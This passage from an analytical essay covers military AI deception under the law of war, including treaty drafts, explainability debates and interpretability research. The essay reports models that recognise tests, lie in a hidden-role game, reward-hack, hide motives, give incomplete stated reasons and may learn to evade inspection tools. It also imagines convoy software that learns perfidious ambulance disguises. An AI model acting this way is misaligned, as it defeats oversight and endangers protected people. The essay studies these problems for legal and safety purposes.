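Another approach, which Drinkall attributes to Mavi and co-authors, is to give models unlawful targeting orders and count how often they refuse. This test would miss self-taught deception almost by definition, because nobody orders it. The commander asks only for the convoy to arrive, so the request contains nothing unlawful for the model to refuse.

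According to the UK AI Security Institute, current models often suspect that they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

### The rules that armies have now

Article 36 is a treaty obligation for the states that have joined the Protocol. Most rules written specifically for military AI are policies, which governments can change more easily than a treaty.

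NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability calls for testing throughout a system's life, within defined uses. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off, which an army would need if its AI began using the red cross emblem to deceive the enemy. The principles set no minimum standard for testing, detection or shutdown, and explainability requires only that people can "appropriately" understand an application.

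American policy is more detailed. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sari, 2026). It requires legal review, realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and further testing after changes to the system. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before fielding. But the directive excludes cyber systems and unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover the cyber-defence agent that poses as the Red Cross or an unarmed supply truck, although both could misuse an emblem. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

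The Geneva draft has a similar gap, because it covers only systems that identify, select and engage targets. The December 2025 version from the GGE on LAWS prohibits the use of such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It also calls for legal reviews, realistic simulations, and human operators who understand what the weapon can and cannot do. It does not mention perfidy or protected signs, though its general requirement to comply with IHL covers them. It also does not use the words "predictability" or "explainability".

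Stop Killer Robots wanted those ideas put back, and the July 2026 draft included them again. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph in that draft that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. The ICRC urged states to keep that paragraph.

The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September, after late changes. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair describes a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances, but does not mention explainability. Austria complained there of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. It would be unsafe to quote the July wording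 as agreed by states. Understanding a weapon's effects is also a lighter requirement than explaining how it works, since a commander may know that the trucks usually arrive without knowing that they are passed off as ambulances.

The convention's 128 states parties considered this text at the review conference in November 2026. They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, since the convention works by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states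 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

### Who could check a rival

No international body can currently enter a laboratory and test a state's weapons software for unlawful deceptions. Each state reviews its own systems, and the December draft only encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the group adopted the September text that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations and that nothing in the report required it to share source code or training data. Russia told the later meeting that states should choose their own methods of human control.

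Other institutions can act after an incident. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, created under Additional Protocol I, can investigate alleged serious violations, but only if the states concerned accept its competence. The International Criminal Court prosecutes individuals and does not certify software. The ICRC can raise a violation with a government in confidence, but it cannot demand the AI system's training records.

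States have a military reason to refuse inspections, besides any wish to hide crimes. An enemy who obtained a list of every disguise a system has learned would know which lawful ruses to expect. Inspection also proves little if the army can load different software the next day. As a partial remedy, a state could give a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software but reveals nothing about its tactics. If the enemy later captured a truck, the neutral body could confirm whether it was running an approved version, but not whether that version should have been approved.

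Allies can assess a system more easily than rivals can, because a government that buys one can insist on seeing the training records and running its own tests. A rival has to judge mainly by what the weapons do. Guards, aid workers and drone cameras can record an ammunition truck under a red cross, which is enough to show misuse of the emblem without access to the code. If the truck used a signal that only a targeting program recognised as medical, witnesses may be able to report only that the guns did not fire.

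## Whether enforcement requires explaining how the strategy arose

Tests and legal reviews mostly examine what a weapon does. Christie and co-authors suggest that enforcing the rules on deception also requires explaining how a deceptive strategy arose. Their argument is only a few sentences long in the 2023 paper, and is roughly as follows.

1. An autonomous weapon has to work out winning strategies without explicit human input, guided by measures such as surviving and destroying targets.
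2. Some of those strategies will be deceptive, as when the negotiation programs of 2017 learned to feign interest in worthless items.
3. The law of war allows some deceptions and forbids others.
4. To keep the weapon lawful, people must be able to tell which deceptions are which.
5. To tell, they must understand and explain how the weapon comes up with its strategies and carries them out.

The first three steps hold for any weapon that learns by pursuing a goal against an enemy who has to guess. Step 4 applies only to armies that want their software to invent deceptions freely. An army can keep the red cross off its trucks without classifying anything if it paints them green and gives the software no panels to control.

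Most of the argument depends on step 5, which Christie and co-authors do not defend separately. They write only that the task "seems to require" such understanding. The step also combines understanding how a deception works with understanding how it arose, though an engineer may know exactly how a truck displays a red cross and have no idea why training produced that behaviour.

### The same paper's defence of opaque weapons

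A few pages earlier, Christie and co-authors argue nearly the opposite. They call a process traceable if people can link its outputs to its inputs, and explainable if people can also state the reason for the link. If a truck's log shows that its panels turn red and white whenever its camera detects a guard, the behaviour is traceable. Explaining it also requires giving the true reason, which might be that guards hold fire at ambulances. Under NATO's principles, people should be able to "appropriately" understand AI, and Christie and co-authors suggest that for some algorithms the appropriate level may be zero.

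They treat deception as a possible exception, because commanders who cannot foresee what a weapon will try may be unable to control it. But explanation is not among the four conditions they set for a weapon to deceive lawfully. The weapon must have the technical ability to deceive, and it must accurately distinguish enemies from friends and third parties, and lawful targets from unlawful ones. It also needs a high degree of secrecy and an exceptionally high degree of trust between itself and the people it works with. They add that an algorithm may find a deceptive move through millions of blind attempts without any ethical wrong, provided it is "constrained to avoid unlawful types of deception".

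These positions are compatible if an army needs an explanation only when it cannot write the constraint without one. An army can bar a neural network from using a red cross without understanding the network. Forbidding every signal that makes an enemy's computer report an ambulance is much harder, because somebody first has to find out which signals do that.

### Accuracy, secrecy and trust

Christie and co-authors give three reasons for allowing weapons that nobody can explain, the first of which is accuracy. An opaque program might misidentify 2 vehicles in every 100, while a simpler one that engineers can read line by line misidentifies 5. Over 10,000 vehicles, the readable program would make 300 more mistakes, and some of the misidentified vehicles may be buses full of civilians. They say an explanation, by contrast, offers only a "conceptual" benefit, because it helps people understand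 an error after it has happened.

This argument is a serious one about recognising targets, but it does not apply to choosing tactics. Engineers have no correct label to check a disguise against, so they can only count how many trucks arrive. In the convoy example, trucks disguised as ambulances arrive more often, so engineers who prefer the better score would prefer the unlawful tactic. To count only lawful arrivals, they would have to know which arrivals were lawful, which is what they needed the explanation for.

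Explanation is also less of a burden than the argument implies. Christie and co-authors concede that explainable systems are not always less accurate. Some newer tools can analyze a finished network without altering it, so the weapon's performance is unchanged and the only added burden is computing time.

Their second reason is secrecy. If engineers write down how a weapon decides, a spy can steal the document, so an army may be safer if it never produces one. Cryptographers usually reject this reasoning and follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Christie and co-authors answer that many defences for AI systems fail badly once an enemy has studied them.

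Armies can classify an explanation, as they do war plans and radio codes, so the risk of disclosure is a poor reason not to have one. The weapon already contains the tactic, and an enemy who captures a working one can replay it. If the army that sent the weapon has avoided explanations on principle, it might then know less about its own deceptions than the enemy does.

The third reason is that people come to trust a system that keeps getting things right, whether or not anyone can explain it. Radiologists rely on opaque software this way. Christie and co-authors also quote a statement from the UN expert talks that commanders may reasonably rely on an automated assessment with a very low rate of false positives, if the circumstances support it.

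Such trust is reasonable where mistakes are eventually discovered. A radiologist, for example, will often learn whether the patient had a tumour. But a commander whose convoys keep arriving can't tell from this whether the software chose a quiet road or posed as an ambulance, and a long run of successes builds the same confidence in either case. The argument from trust is therefore weakest for deception, although this is where Christie and co-authors demand the most trust.

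### Four things to explain

People who ask for an explanation of a military system may want different things. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability among the things "transparency" covers. For the rules on deception, it is more useful to distinguish explanations by their subject, which can be the system's behaviour, the effect on the enemy, the purpose of the deception, or its origin in training.

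| Explanation of | In the checkpoint case | Main evidence | Legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The panels showed a red cross | Logs, video, witnesses | Did the army misuse a protected emblem? |
| Effect | The guards took the truck for an ambulance and held fire | Testimony, trials with soldiers, output of the enemy's classifiers | Did the deception invite a belief about legal protection? |
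| Purpose | The red cross raised the reward because it made guards hold fire | Simulations that vary how guards respond | Did anyone who knew of this intend to betray that belief? |
| Origin | Simulated guards spared ambulances, and the software could display anything | Reward, simulator, training records | What else might the system learn, and what did its developers want? |

Proving misuse of the red cross requires showing only what the system did. For the white flag, the misuse must also be shown to be deliberate. Perfidy requires proof of both the deception's effect and an intent to betray. That intent must be a person's, so the purpose a deception served in the software matters mainly as evidence of what the people using it knew at the time.

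No rule on deception directly depends on how the strategy arose. A lawyer conducting a weapons review may still need an explanation of its origin to anticipate what the weapon could do next, and a prosecutor may need one to show that developers wanted the AI to use the deception.

Explaining the purpose also does not require anyone to examine the network's internals. Ward and colleagues' causal test explains it by varying the enemy's response. This is a full explanation, true to how the system behaves.

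### A red cross, a breakdown and a flashing light

Misuse of the red cross is the easy case. An inspector can find the breach in the display records, and a filter can prevent it, even if nobody knows why the software displayed that sign. Knowing the reason helps engineers repair the software, because they can then anticipate that it may use another protected sign next.

Suppose an armed truck learns to stop, open its doors and release smoke, and its gun kills the soldiers who walk over to inspect it. Christie and co-authors would call this perfidy, but if the soldiers merely thought the truck was broken, they were not relying on any legal protection. If the truck also had a dummy driver that slumped over the wheel, and the soldiers held fire because they believed a man was wounded, the deception would have exploited their obedience to the law.

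The truck's log looks much the same in both versions, so its behaviour alone does little to distinguish them. Testers could show recordings to their own soldiers and ask what they would do and why. They could also rerun the simulation with guards who would shoot a wounded driver but are still curious about wrecks. If the truck kills as many guards as before, curiosity was enough, but if the trick stops working, it depended on the protection of the wounded. The answer is the same whether the slumped driver first appeared early or late in training.

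The flashing lights that turn enemy drones away are a harder case, because nobody can tell by looking at them whether they imitate an ambulance. Examining the convoy software could easily fail to settle the question, even though this is where it seems most useful. The reward favors patterns that turn drones away, whether or not the software represents why they turn. Its network may therefore contain nothing that corresponds to an ambulance, just as the robot hand that fooled its reviewers had no representation of a reviewer. Engineers could then fully explain how the software chose the pattern without learning whether the pattern exploits legal protection.

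The output of the drones' classifier shows why they turn away. In a simulator, the army controls the classifier as well, so engineers can record its output each time a drone turns away. If that output is "ambulance", they have found the problem. If the trucks learned the pattern in the field against real enemy drones, the army may have to capture a drone to see how its classifier labels the trucks.

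How the pattern arose can provide indirect evidence. Engineers could train the software again in two simulators, one in which the drones spare ambulances and one in which they don't. If the pattern appears only in the first, it probably imitates something protected. Of the three cases, only this one may depend on how training produced the strategy, and even here checking a record of the classifier's output would be quicker and more reliable.

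Step 5 is therefore too strong as a general claim. An army can detect and stop a false use of the red cross emblem without explaining where it came from. Even a full explanation of how the army's own software chose a signal need not establish whether the signal is lawful.

Knowing how such strategies arise is more useful before anyone has seen one, because reviewers can then predict that the software will probably learn to appear legally protected, though not which signal it will use. They can make this prediction by reading the human-written reward and simulator, without understanding how the network works internally.

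### Judging by results

The debate about whether results are enough is older than Christie and co-authors' paper. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) wrote that AI should do what people expect and do it "for intelligible reasons". These are separate demands, since an army may be able to predict a system that it does not understand. In *Mystery Machines*, its announcement of the study, UNIDIR complained that nobody had made clear what role predictability or intelligibility plays in following existing law, or how to measure and enforce the right level of each.

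Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, found that IHL does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that using a fully opaque system could still violate it. An army that cannot predict or explain a system's behavior cannot properly carry out its other legal duties, from the weapon's development to the period after its use. They urged states to build interpretability into these systems during development.

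*Performance or Explainability?* (2023), by the same authors, considers what to do when performance and explainability conflict. It concludes that IHL sets a minimum for each, and that once a system meets both minimums, performance should come first. Suppose an army requires that at least 70 of every 100 trucks arrive lawfully, and that records be sufficient to reconstruct what each truck displayed and why the guards let it pass. Program A gets 90 trucks through but keeps no records. Program B gets 80 through and keeps the required records. Program C gets 72 through, and engineers can read every rule it follows. Under this guideline, the army should choose B.

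The guideline seems sensible for deception as long as "performance" means lawful performance. Otherwise, it would favour a program that succeeds by sending out false ambulances. Much also depends on the minimum level of explanation a state requires. For software that can choose only among approved decoys, a record of its behaviour may be enough. For software that invents signals, the minimum should also include the signals' effect and purpose, since without these nobody can tell a ruse from perfidy. Not everyone accepts that performance should come first once the minimum is met. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* argues that AI explainability needs to become a priority again.

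A more basic problem with relying on results is that tests miss triggers nobody thought of, such as the scanner that makes a truck show a red cross. If engineers could prove that the truck's choice of panel colour depended only on the landscape, they could rule out that failure without having imagined the scanner. This is the best argument for looking inside a network, because no number of tests can provide such a proof. Nobody can yet provide one for a large neural network either, but a panel that can physically display only green and brown already rules out a red cross.

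### The comparison with soldiers

Armies select and train soldiers, give them orders, watch what they do and punish those who break the law, but they don't inspect soldiers' brains before sending them to war. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) considers the complaint that AI cannot explain itself alongside the limits of human deliberation. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, compares how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with IHL, while much of the legal debate considers only the machines.

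The comparison between software and soldiers has some force. A soldier who explains why he fired may be giving a reason he thought of afterwards, in good faith or not. Courts know this and also infer intent from conduct. Soldiers also improvise in ways that surprise their commanders, as Christie and co-authors point out, and armies value them for it. If software misused protected signs less often than soldiers do, it would be odd to reject it because nobody could interpret its network while still relying on soldiers, whose minds nobody can read either.

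Armies can trust soldiers without examining their brains partly because they already know so much about people. A soldier who hears that he must not pose as a medic will understand that the rule also covers a white van with a stretcher in the back. The convoy software lacks this understanding and scores each new signal as another option. Language models come closer, since they have learned from human writing what a red cross means. But a model that can recognise a harmful act may still commit it, as Claude Mythos 5 did in AISI's simulations.

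Punishment can also deter soldiers but not software. A soldier tempted to fake a surrender knows that he may go to prison for it, and his comrades learn from his trial. With software, the threat of punishment has to deter the people who built and deployed it, which is possible only if they can find out what the software does. An explanation gives them what a soldier would get from his own conscience and memory.

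Software is easier to judge than a soldier in one respect. Engineers can run a trained policy through the same checkpoint scenario 1,000 times, erasing its memory after each run and changing one fact about the guards. They can also compare it with copies saved earlier in training. No army can do either with a soldier, so the comparison between the two only partly supports each side. It shows that the law does not require reading the mind of whoever acted, but an army that declines to run these experiments gives up evidence it never had about people, and can hardly argue that it treated the machine like any other soldier.

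### Labels that stay silent during a lie

Some researchers are trying to detect deception directly from a model's internal activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks the activity into thousands of "features". Another AI then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it, with labels such as "deception and betrayal".

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether these labels are useful when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the Fascists. They gave the model that role and an invented record of the first rounds. The other players then asked which side it was on. The model would probably lose if it told the truth, but might win if it lied. The rules forbade lying but let the winner pardon the offence. All 38 models in the test lied at least once.

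In Google's Gemma, most features with labels about deception stayed inactive during the lies, and only one about secrecy responded reliably. The researchers then tried to control Meta's Llama 3.3 by turning more than 100 such features up or down. The model still lied about its side, although the same method stopped it from mentioning bananas.

A second experiment, which used 149 prompts about insider trading, had better results. The researchers ignored the labels and compared overall patterns of activity, which separated the cases where the model made the illegal trade from those where it refused. But the features that differed most included ones for financial transactions and for code that executes trades, so the method may have detected trading more than dishonesty.

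The study is small, with between 2 and 30 games per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. It still gives reason to doubt that an army could find a "deception" feature in a network and switch it off. Even a perfect deception feature would not be enough, because it would also respond to lawful ruses such as inflatable tanks. Enforcement requires a way to distinguish deceptions that exploit legal protection from the rest, which the researchers were not looking for.

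Other methods have done better at related tasks. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or earning reward by cheating at the task. To detect the signal as the model works, the company built probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons, which need no extra training. The neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

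It is unclear how far such probes would help with self-taught deception. To train a probe on labelled examples, developers must already have examples of the trick or of something similar. Also, a truck that gets through by posing as an ambulance is completing its task as the reward defines it, so a signal that accompanies cheating may never appear.

### Turning activity into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool, introduced by Anthropic in May 2026, that describes a language model's internal activity in ordinary text. One copy of a language model receives a list of numbers from inside the model under study and writes a short description. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the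 original, and it does not change the model under study.

This procedure does not require the description to be true. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activity, but it may also contain invented details. In one case, the description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a passage that did not contain them. Anyone can catch that kind of error by reading the passage, but an error about what the model was about to do is much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and check them by other methods.

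In one check, the researchers altered a description to see whether the model's behaviour would follow. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, the tool's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. The poem changed accordingly in about half of the attempts. So the descriptions can capture something that influences what the model does, though not dependably.

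The tool has also helped explain where a behaviour came from. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. That led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. This is the kind of explanation that Christie and co-authors ask for. But the investigation began because people had noticed the Russian answers, and they might never notice a false medical signal that only enemy drones can recognise.

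Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well the tool finds hidden motives. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a secret motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor identified the motive less than 3% of the time with other tools and 12% to 15% of the time with the new one. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though it had information that the model was hiding something.

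These tools are better suited to a language model that plans a convoy than to the policy that drives the truck. The tool that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under study, and a driving policy cannot produce text. For networks that learn by self-play, the closest success comes from chess. Schut and colleagues (2025) searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, for concepts absent from human games. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts and then found more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions. So people can sometimes learn a strategy that a machine invented. But chess players see the whole board, and the grandmasters did not have to work out what an opponent wrongly believed.

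### Whether a model's stated reasons are true

A language model can also write down its reasons for an officer to read. This would be the easiest explanation to obtain if the reasons were complete, but Anthropic's tests show that they often are not. In a trial of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, descriptions of its internal activity indicated that it suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never said so. On a set of standard programming problems the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. The tool that generates these descriptions can produce false ones, but the figures varied as expected, and rewriting the tests to be more realistic lowered them.

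Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

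The danger for an army is a plan that gives a true but incomplete reason. An AI planner may report that it chose vehicle profile C because convoys with that profile have lost fewer trucks, but leave out that profile C looks like an ambulance. It may not have needed to put that into words to reach its decision. It would be more useful for the officer reviewing the plan to ask what the enemy will think the vehicles are than to ask for the planner's reasons, because the officer can check the answer against a picture of the truck.

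Training can make matters worse because models can learn to manipulate or evade the tools used to inspect them, a problem that Chen and colleagues list among the main unsolved ones in the field. Like a second model that judges plans, these tools are more trustworthy if developers keep their results out of the training reward.

### Using an explanation as an alarm

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. It now concentrates on work that should improve safety within about 6 to 18 months, including investigations of incidents in which people need to know why a model acted as it did. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic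 Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar change of direction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. A rule that allowed armies to use only fully explained networks would therefore require something that two leading research groups no longer treat as their main goal.

An imperfect tool can still help if lawyers use it to decide what to read first. Suppose a planning model writes 100,000 convoy plans over a war, and 100 of them exploit legal protection. A monitor flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful plans, or 4,995. The lawyers then read 5,085 plans instead of 100,000 and find 90 of the 100 unlawful ones.

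Fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged plans are unlawful, so it would be foolish to punish anyone or scrap a lawful ruse because of a flag alone. The monitor also misses 10 unlawful plans. An action filter can stop any of those that involve a listed emblem, even if nobody can explain how the plan arose. The rest will go ahead unless an officer notices what the trucks look like.
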